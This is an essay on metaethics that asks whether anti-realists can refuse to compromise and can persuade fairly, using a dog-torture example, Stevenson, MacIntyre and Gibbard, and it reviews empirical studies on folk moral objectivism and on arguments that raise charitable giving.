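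Enoch had already answered a similar suggestion from Finlay. Enoch says that the moral opinion of someone who wants to torture a dog gives us no reason to torture it, whereas impartiality implies that it gives us a weak reason, which the dog's interests outweigh. Sepielli replies that we can think everybody matters without thinking that everything they want matters. Philosophers often hold that offensive tastes, such as a taste for other people's humiliation, count for little or nothing. Some realists face this difficulty too. Hewitt, for example, holds that the torturer's pleasure does count in favour of the torture.

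Even a simple subjectivist can answer that she wants to compromise when people disagree about restaurants but stand firm when they disagree about how to treat dogs, a reply Sepielli credits to Devlin Russell. Enoch will find this a poor explanation, but only someone who has already rejected subjectivism has grounds to object that it appeals to what she wants.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain the difference by what a moral judgement is about. To think an act is right is, roughly, to think that it takes proper account of everyone's interests. The friend who insists on tennis hasn't taken account of what the other friend wants. The rescuer has already considered the man's amusement and decided that it doesn't justify the dog's pain, so if she then tossed a coin, she would be counting his wishes twice.

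They also explain why moral attitudes would be special even if there were no moral facts. Perhaps these attitudes serve to help people cooperate. Attitudes with that function would lead friends to take turns choosing what to do. But they also have to guide people when interests clash, and they couldn't do that if people treated them as just another preference to bargain over. This directly answers Enoch's complaint that anti-realists can't say what makes moral attitudes special. The explanation fits disputes between people better than the case of the dog, because the dog won't be cooperating with anyone, but it explains why the rescuer doesn't treat her opposition to cruelty as she treats her taste in films.

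Impartiality might also be a matter of motive. People are partial when they favour an outcome because it benefits them, their friends or people of their own race. The rescuer wants the dog to stop suffering, and would want this whichever dog it was and whoever had found it. Her desire is about the dog, not herself, and she needn't be thinking about satisfying it. So even a crude subjectivist can refuse to compromise without favouring herself. A man who wanted all dogs to suffer, whoever owned them, would also be free of favouritism, so this account has to add that an impartial desire aims at someone's well-being. Enoch could object that the aim of promoting well-being is only another preference. But he originally complained that the rescuer would be giving her preference extra weight because it was hers, which she isn't doing.

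Sinclair relies on a psychological difference between moral attitudes and tastes. People typically endorse their moral attitudes on reflection, resist losing them, care about them deeply and hope that others will come to share them. He imagines two nations that both claim a small island in the river between them. The island is central to each nation's sense of its history, and no objective fact settles who has the better claim. He thinks each nation is entitled to refuse to toss a coin for it. If so, people can be entitled to refuse to give way even when there is no truth about who is right.

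The drawback is that both sides are then entitled to insist. The man in the original story is only enjoying himself, but someone who sincerely believed in tormenting animals, perhaps as a sacred duty, could hold his ground as firmly as the rescuer. An expressivist can still condemn him, but since his conviction runs as deep as hers, she would have to argue that cruelty doesn't deserve the same respect.

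Enoch's argument shows that an anti-realist mustn't treat moral attitudes like tastes in entertainment. Few anti-realists do, and the critics have given the rescuer several good reasons not to compromise. But even if she is right to refuse a compromise, she could still treat the man unfairly in trying to change his mind.

### Stevenson's two methods

Stevenson thought that people settle moral disputes by rational and nonrational methods. They use rational methods to try to change each other's beliefs. According to *Charles L. Stevenson* (2013), he held that rational argument is of no further use once people agree on the facts but still disagree in attitude. They then turn to nonrational methods, though they often use these earlier too. The most important is persuasion, which relies on the emotional effect of words, metaphors, gestures and tone of voice. The rescuer uses a rational method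 when she explains that the yelping isn't a reflex, and persuasion when she calls the man a coward in a voice that makes his friends wince.

Stevenson built persuasion into the meaning of moral words. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures gives one of Stevenson's rough translations of "truthfulness is good" as "I approve of truthfulness; do so too". The second half urges the listener to approve but gives him no reason to. The lecturer objected that, on Stevenson's theory, no way of behaving is strictly more reasonable than any other. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare thought that Stevenson encouraged "propaganda". In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare distinguished telling someone to do something from getting him to do it. If the rescuer only wants to get the man to stop, she can use whatever works, but if she tells him he ought to stop, she answers the question of what he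 should do, and he can accept or reject her answer.

Stevenson saw moral discussion as mutual influence rather than a contest in manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a disagreement may be an occasion for "an interchange of aims", with each side influencing the other to the benefit of both. Persuasion in his sense isn't obviously unfair. A vivid description of the dog's terror works on the emotions, but it may also be accurate and make the man notice something he has been ignoring.

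The more serious problem is with Stevenson's account of reasons. He counted as a reason any factual statement that the speaker thinks likely to change the listener's attitude. Suppose the torturer hates his neighbour, and the rescuer truthfully tells him that the neighbour tortures dogs too. He stops because he hates having something in common with the neighbour. By Stevenson's definition she has given him a reason, though most people would say that the neighbour's habits have no bearing on whether he should hurt the dog. The distinction between rational methods and persuasion therefore doesn't match the distinction between fair and unfair influence, because a speaker can trick someone with a statement of fact or appeal honestly to their emotions.

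### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism, the early form of expressivism that Ayer and Stevenson held, leaves no way to distinguish fair from unfair influence. Mahon's *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* notes that emotivism is prominent in the book. MacIntyre starts from Kant's distinction between treating people as ends and treating them as means. I treat you as an end if I offer you what I think are good reasons and leave you to judge them. I treat you as a means if I use whatever influence will make you serve my purposes. MacIntyre thinks I can treat you as an end only by appealing to impersonal standards, which don't depend on what either of us wants.

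If emotivism is true, there are no such standards, and anyone who seems to be giving moral reasons is only trying to bring other people's attitudes into line with his own. An outline of the book from Dallas Baptist University describes the resulting social world as "a meeting place of individual wills and competing desires". MacIntyre thought modern managers already live in this world, caring about effectiveness and taking their goals for granted.

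His argument treats two questions as one: whether a consideration really is a good reason, and whether the speaker offers it honestly as one. Suppose two anti-realists want to save the dog. One tells the man to look at how frightened it is. She thinks its fear matters, expects him to see what she is doing, and would listen if he had an answer. The other tells him, falsely, that the dog belongs to a violent gangster. They treat the man very differently, and we can describe the difference without deciding whether there are moral facts. A realist could tell the same lie, and might find it easier to excuse if she was certain that she knew the moral truth.

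MacIntyre has a stronger case about the man who has never cared about any animal. If his reasons depend on what he wants, the honest woman can't give him a moral reason to stop, so she can only change his attitude in some other way. But the same is true of a realist once the man has rejected the realist's reasons.

### Gibbard on making demands in conversation

In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard recalls that he first described the state of mind behind a normative claim as "accepting a system of norms". Someone who says "you ought to stop" to the torturer seems to do more than tell him which norms she accepts. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard says that she also makes a conversational demand that the torturer accept what she says and come to share her state of mind.

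People make similar demands when they state facts. A driver who tells another that the bridge is down expects to be believed, and the other driver has good reason to believe him, because he has probably just seen the river. It is harder to say why the torturer should comply with the rescuer's demand, and Gibbard worries that she may only be browbeating him. She avoids this if she can lead him to her conclusion through Socratic questions that he answers from his own norms. She also avoids it if he has his own grounds to trust her judgement, perhaps because he knows that she is usually level-headed and he is drunk. If he shares none of her norms and sees no reason to defer to her, she can only repeat the demand.

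Pérez Carballo and Santorio, in *Communication for Expressivists*, argue that people who discuss normative questions must presuppose that there is one standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. On their account, the rescuer speaks to the torturer as someone who ought to end up agreeing with her. The presupposition isn't false just because he never agrees, since it is about what he ought to think, not what he will think. It is also a normative claim, so an expressivist can accept it. But the torturer will probably reject it along with the rest of what she says, and if he does, it won't stop her demand from feeling like browbeating to him.

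### Drawing the line without moral facts

Anti-realists can reply to MacIntyre that the line between reasoning with people and manipulating them is a moral one, and that they can draw it as they draw other moral lines. Stevenson himself thought the choice between methods of persuasion was an ethical question. An expressivist who says it is wrong to trick people into agreeing with her opposes such tricks, including those that would help her own side.

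The story about the hated neighbour is a good test of this reply because an expressivist must be able to say why the neighbour's habits are no reason to stop. She can say that they make no difference to what happens to the dog. She would also be unhappy to discover that one of her own moral views came from a grudge. Leslie Allan, who defends a theory like Stevenson's, understandably finds Stevenson's account of private deliberation as self-persuasion inadequate. If a woman who is unsure about eating eggs wanted only a settled attitude, she could take a pill that gave her one. She would rather think about how hens live. So she already distinguishes considerations from mere causes in her own thinking, and she can treat other people fairly by offering them only what she would accept as a consideration herself.

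MacIntyre might answer that the expressivist's condemnation of manipulation is just another attitude that she is trying to get others to share. But his charge was that, for an emotivist, reasoning with someone is the same as manipulating him, and it isn't. He can still object that her opposition to manipulation isn't observer-independent. That objection applies equally to her opposition to torture, so it gives no separate reason to think her persuasion is unfair.

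A preference-based anti-realist can call persuasion fair if the listener would endorse it once he understood how the speaker was influencing him. The man who loves his own dog might later thank the rescuer for reminding him of it, but he would hardly thank her for the lie about the gangster. If a man would never endorse giving up cruelty, she can use open pressure, such as a threat to call the police. That threat isn't disguised as a moral argument, and most people would think it fair. An error theorist can describe all these differences and prefer to be honest. She can also deny that her persuasion is unfair, but only because she thinks nothing is unfair.

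So an expressivist can deny that she is only pressuring the torturer. She will say that the dog's agony bears on what he ought to do, and that she can tell him about it without tricking him.

### Saying "objectively" for effect

Suppose an anti-realist rescuer has noticed that people back down more readily when she says "objectively wrong" than when she just says "wrong". If she adds "objectively" for that reason, she may be deceiving them.

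A quasi-realist needn't be dishonest when she calls an action "objectively wrong" to persuade someone. She takes the phrase to mean "wrong whatever anyone thinks", treats this as a moral claim, and believes it. She would say the same in a philosophy seminar. Choosing a word for its effect isn't dishonest if the word is also accurate. For example, a doctor may say "cancer" instead of "growth" because she wants the patient to take the diagnosis seriously.

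A preference-based anti-realist who tells the torturer that his act is wrong independently of all observers is lying, because she thinks nothing is wrong in that way. She might instead use "objectively" to mean something she does believe, such as "by standards that nearly everyone shares". This is close to what Stevenson, in a 1938 paper, called a persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new meaning but keeps its emotional force in order to redirect people's attitudes. A speaker who says that real courage is admitting one's fear does this openly, so her listeners can reject the new meaning. If the anti-realist redefines "objectively" only in her own head, the torturer can't reject the new meaning, and he gives way because he still understands the word in its old sense.

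MacIntyre similarly suspected that people had come to use moral language as a whole to express their preferences, while it still sounded like an appeal to impersonal standards, so that its meaning hid what they were doing, sometimes even from themselves. If he is right, a speaker can mislead others without intending to.

The rescuer can check her own honesty by asking whether the word would still persuade people if she explained it. Suppose a hesitant bystander asks, "Do you mean that it's a fact, like the fact that it's raining?" She might answer that she means it would be wrong even if the whole town enjoyed it, because of what it does to the dog. If he then helps her, she hasn't taken advantage of a misunderstanding. If she instead says yes to keep him from walking away, even though she thinks the two are quite different, she has lied to him. If he never asks and she is counting on him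 to misunderstand, she is misleading him, though she hasn't lied.

Deceiving him might still be the right thing to do. Many people would approve of her falsely telling the torturer that the police were on their way, and they could approve of her dishonestly calling his action "objectively" wrong for the same reason. Realists face a similar temptation to sound more certain than they are.

A quasi-realist who calls an act "objectively wrong" can mislead people without intending to. If they take the phrase to mean that we detect a separate kind of fact when we make moral judgements, she is letting them believe something she rejects. They understand her correctly if they take it to mean only that approval wouldn't make the act right.

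## What speakers mean and whether claims of objectivity persuade

Whether a quasi-realist misleads listeners by saying "objectively wrong" depends on what they take the phrase to mean. Error theorists also rely on the claim that ordinary speakers aim to state observer-independent facts. Enoch's three tests provide evidence about what speakers mean, but only from each reader's own reactions. Psychologists have put similar questions to larger groups and have also studied whether talk of objectivity changes what people do.

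### Do people treat moral questions as objective?

*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and reports that the same person will often treat one moral question as objective and another as relative, and that people disagree about which questions are objective. Philosophers have mostly assumed instead that ordinary people think all moral questions have objective answers.

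Much of this research uses a method from Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008). They gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and plain fact. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then told them that someone else had disagreed with some of their answers, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. An answer counted as fully objective if the student called the statement true or false and thought that one of the two people must be mistaken. Of 100 answers about ethics, 50 were fully objective, 28 met only one of these conditions, 11 met neither, and 11 didn't fit the scale.

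In a second experiment, with 76 students, Goodwin and Darley replaced the question about truth and opinion with the simpler question of whether there could be a correct answer. This time 107 of 152 answers about ethics were fully objective. In both experiments the students treated ethics as much more objective than taste, and in the second they treated it as about as objective as plain fact.

The averages hide large differences between topics:

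| Topic of the statement | Called it an opinion (first experiment) | Said there was no correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank | 39% | 17% |
| Racial discrimination | 46% | 21% |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 64% | 47% |
| Assisted death | 90% | 83% |
| Abortion | 92% | 78% |
| Driving on the left (a convention) | 12% | 17% |

Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, gave the same kind of answer for every ethical statement. The students also agreed strongly with many of the statements about taste but still called those opinions, so they weren't just using "true" to mean that they agreed strongly.

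In the last row of the table, most students thought that the statement about driving was true and had a correct answer, even though which side of the road people should drive on obviously depends on what their society has decided. This matters for reading the other rows, because calling a moral statement true needn't mean thinking that it is true independently of any observer.

The question about disagreement is better, because the students were less inclined to say that someone who disagreed about a convention was mistaken. But it can't identify realists either, because a quasi-realist also thinks that anyone who approves of robbing banks is mistaken, and so does a relativist like Harman if the two people who disagree share a morality. A student who says "he's mistaken" may only be repeating that robbery is wrong.

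In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argues that four well-known early studies, including Goodwin and Darley's, do not support the claim that ordinary people are realists. *How to Measure Moral Realism* (Pölzler 2018) lists ten worries about such research and recommends ways to deal with them. A 2020 survey by Pölzler and Jennifer Wright offered people more answers to choose from, so that those who denied that a moral truth was independent of observers could say what it depended on. Moss and colleagues cite this survey among recent studies in which people treat moral questions as relative more often than as objective.

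*Moral progress, knowledge and error* similarly reports that most participants didn't believe a whole society could improve morally, or be in error, by an objective standard. They thought that moral progress, knowledge and error were less objective than their counterparts in science, and at most slightly more objective than those in matters of convention or personal preference. The result held for a general sample and for a sample of philosophers and philosophy students. The philosophers' result is surprising because in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. The study's sample included students, but the wording of the questions may also matter a great deal.

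Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants don't interpret these questions as questions about the nature of morality, or at least not in the way researchers intend, so the problem isn't only the wording. When someone says that two people who disagree about abortion could both be right, she may be thinking that the two have different pregnancies in mind, or that neither should be rude to the other. If Bush and Moss are right, the newer studies don't show that most people are anti-realists, any more than the older ones showed that most are realists.

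A later experiment supports them. Moss and colleagues showed people statements by an objectivist and a relativist, each of whom said explicitly that their view applied to *all* moral issues. Afterwards, 42 per cent of participants said that at least one of the two had been talking about only some moral issues. Perhaps they couldn't believe that anyone would hold either view about every moral issue.

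### Answers that depend on the company

People's answers also change with the social situation. Matthew Fisher and colleagues found in 2017 that people were less objectivist about controversial moral issues after a cooperative conversation than after a competitive one. They proposed that competition puts people in a mindset to win the argument, while cooperation puts them in a mindset to learn from it.

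Moss and colleagues doubt this explanation. If there is no objective fact about an issue, there is less for the two people to learn from each other, so it's unclear why wanting to learn would make anyone a relativist. Fisher and colleagues also didn't measure participants' views before the conversations, which makes it hard to tell whether cooperation lowered objectivism or competition raised it.

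Moss and colleagues prefer the explanation that people use these statements to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. People say "there's no right answer" to end an argument amicably, much as they say "it's a matter of taste" when they disagree about food. They say "there is a right answer" to show an ally that they will stand firm. This might explain why people are more objectivist about an issue when they believe that nearly everyone agrees with them, although they might also reasonably take wide agreement as a sign that there is a fact to agree on.

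To test part of this, Moss and colleagues asked 210 Americans to rate a man called John based on one remark. Half read that John thought there could be at most one correct answer to a moral disagreement, and the other half read that he thought each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant, more empathetic, better in character and better company. A second study, in which 200 people rated both kinds of speaker, gave the same results, except that participants also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

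Both of those studies were about morality in general. In a third, 440 people rated speakers who took a stand on particular issues, and the ratings varied with whether the speaker agreed with the rater. In a fourth, people changed their answers when asked to reply in whatever way would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when simply told that such a person would be evaluating them. So people clearly judge one another by what they say about objectivity, but it's much less clear that they choose what to say for that reason.

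The rescuer should keep the ratings in mind, because if she tells the torturer that his act is *objectively* wrong, he may hear mainly that she doesn't intend to listen to him. She may be happy for him to hear that while the dog is howling. A bystander who agrees with her may hear a promise that she won't back down.

### What follows if usage is mixed

If the studies are roughly right, people only sometimes mean "wrong whatever anyone thinks". This would weaken the realist's appeal to appearances, at least in the version Pölzler discusses, which relies on how ordinary people experience morality. Hopster also concludes that the surveys challenge arguments for realism. A realist could limit the argument to cases like robbery and torture, where most people seem to be objectivists. But if appearances count in favour of realism about robbery, they should count against realism about abortion, and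 few realists want to say that robbery is objectively wrong while the morality of abortion is a matter of opinion.

Realists can answer that surveys record quick reactions. Critics of experimental philosophy, discussed by Hopster, say that questionnaires are a poor way to find out what people are committed to on reflection. Someone who calls abortion a matter of opinion might just mean that the question is hard and she doesn't want a fight. But if she would be horrified to learn that she had been wrong about it, she is treating it as a question people can get wrong. Enoch's tests are meant to detect this sort of commitment. Survey answers don't refute those tests, however many people tick "opinion", but they do make it riskier to assume that everybody would react as Enoch does.

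Mixed usage is a bigger problem for error theorists, because their argument assumes that moral talk as a whole is meant to describe observer-independent facts. If only some of it is, then only some of it is mistaken, and the rescuer could go on saying "this is wrong" in one of the other senses. An error theorist can reply that people don't always know what their words commit them to. Most people who talk about the sun rising have never considered whether the phrase implies that the sun moves. That's fair, but the error theorist then needs other evidence about what "wrong" commits people to.

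Preference-based anti-realists might seem to benefit most, especially Finlay, whose theory predicts some variation because he thinks that what "ought" recommends depends on the end under discussion. But they still have to explain why a large share of people say that someone who disagrees about robbery is surely mistaken. Harman doesn't have to explain this, because he recommends a way of talking and doesn't claim that everyone already talks that way.

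The surveys settle very little for expressivists, because most of the "objectivist" answers are as compatible with quasi-realism as with realism. Expressivists would have more reason to worry if many people used "wrong" simply to report what their culture forbids. Those people would be describing something, so expressivism would be a false account of what *they* mean.

### Does talk of objectivity change what people do?

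In Young and Durwin's *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012), a canvasser for a children's charity spoke to 138 people near subway stations in and around Boston. Before describing the charity, he asked some people whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever in the world you're from. He asked others whether they agreed that our culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. He asked a third group neither question. People in the first group were about twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups.

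The canvasser was one of the two researchers and knew what they hoped to find, but they report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know. In an online version, 191 people said how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online surveys, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

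The results of the two experiments are less similar than the averages suggest. On the street, the realist question made more people give. Online, 80 per cent of those who read it said they would give something, compared with 90 per cent in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. The realist group's average was higher because more of them offered the full $20.

It's also doubtful that the experiments tested belief in realism. Nearly everyone said yes to whichever question they got, including the one that said there were no absolute right answers, so the answers are weak evidence of what anybody believed beforehand. And the "realist" question is about whether the same things are right and wrong everywhere, not whether they are so independently of all observers. A quasi-realist could honestly ask it and answer yes. The distinction seems to matter in practice, because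 *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement (2019)* found that people who thought moral truth was universal had more punitive attitudes to norm-breakers, while people who thought it was independent had less punitive attitudes.

So the study supports, at most, the claim that reminding people of shared moral standards just before asking them for money makes them more generous. The rescuer can give that reminder whatever her metaethical view. The study gives no sign that anti-realist talk makes people less generous, since those who heard it gave about as much as those who heard nothing on the subject.

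In a 2013 study by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak, people who had read a case for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a task with a raffle prize than people who had read a case for moral absolutism. The kind of anti-realism matters here too. Someone who has just read that morality is relative to cultures or individuals may take that as permission to do as he likes, which an expressivist or an error theorist would not give him.

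Neither finding appears to have been directly replicated, and studies like these warrant caution. Young and Durwin compare their result with a 2008 experiment in which people cheated less after writing down the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories later repeated that experiment with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the effect, as reported in Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018). That doesn't refute Young and Durwin, who used a different reminder and measured donations. But their street experiment had fewer than 50 people in each group, which is a small sample for an effect as large as a single question doubling donations.

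There is some informal evidence that people can act on demanding moral views without thinking them objective. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give away a substantial part of their income. Birnbaum (2025), in *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area*, reports asking about 50 people at one of their conferences whether they were moral realists. Anti-realists outnumbered realists by about two to one. A few months later, Bentham's Bulldog (2025), opening an argument about moral objectivity on the movement's forum in *Debate*, mentioned being a realist "unlike a lot of effective altruists". Birnbaum's poll suggests that one can reject realism and still take other people's suffering seriously enough to organise one's life around it, though it can't show whether the realists gave more than the anti-realists.

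### Arguments that raised donations

The best evidence about what does persuade people comes from a contest. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues had repeatedly tried to write arguments that would make people give more to charity. Moving stories about rescued children worked, but ordinary philosophical arguments that giving is good, or is a duty, did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the arguments had just been badly written, so they offered a prize for one that worked.

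They received about 100 entries, tested 20 of them on about 2,500 people, and then compared the best five with a passage from a school science textbook. Each reader had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to give away. Readers of the textbook passage gave an average of $2.58. The averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, but they differed too little to show that any one argument was better than the rest.

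Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They explain that trachoma, an eye infection, slowly blinds children in poor countries, and that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind. They ask how much you would pay to save your own child's sight, and suggest you would pay at least a thousand times that amount if you could. They then argue that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as your own child's, so it is good to support the agencies that treat them.

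The argument's two moral claims are that these children's suffering matters to a certain degree and that helping them is good. Neither is a claim that anything is objectively wrong, or even that keeping the money is wrong. Realists, expressivists and most preference-based anti-realists can assert both. Much like the rescuer's appeal to the man who loves his own dog, the argument starts from something the reader already cares about and leaves the reader to explain why the concern should stop there.

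Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two co-authors followed this up in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, which tested 90 arguments on 8,982 people. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed how much good a small sum could do. Appeals to religion, to experts and to the reader's own interests were among the less successful. The argument with the highest average includes something like a debunking argument: we care more about nearby children because our ancestors lived in small groups and distrusted outsiders, but we don't have to go along with this. Street uses this kind of explanation against moral realism, but here it removes an excuse for not giving.

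In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues also found in a preregistered experiment that a philosophical argument can persuade people to donate. They based the argument on Singer's comparison between a distant child in poverty and a child drowning in a shallow pond.

All these experiments measured small gifts that people made, or promised, just after reading a text. Some readers may have wanted to please the researchers, and nobody knows how many would still have been giving a year later. It is also much easier to persuade readers to give up part of a prize they haven't yet won than to persuade a man to stop hurting a dog for fun.

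An argument's success in persuading people also isn't evidence for its conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could have run the same contest for arguments in favour of keeping the money, and one of those would have won. Even if adding "objectively" to a moral claim doubled its effect on people, that wouldn't make realism more likely to be true. An anti-realist can use the contest to answer the charge that she has nothing persuasive to say, but not to show that there are no objective moral facts.

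The contest doesn't show that the word is useless either, because the researchers coded the 90 arguments for twenty features and a claim to objectivity wasn't one of them. To find out, someone would have to give half the readers an argument that says "it is wrong to let this happen" and the other half the same argument with "objectively" added, then ask both groups what they took the sentence to mean.
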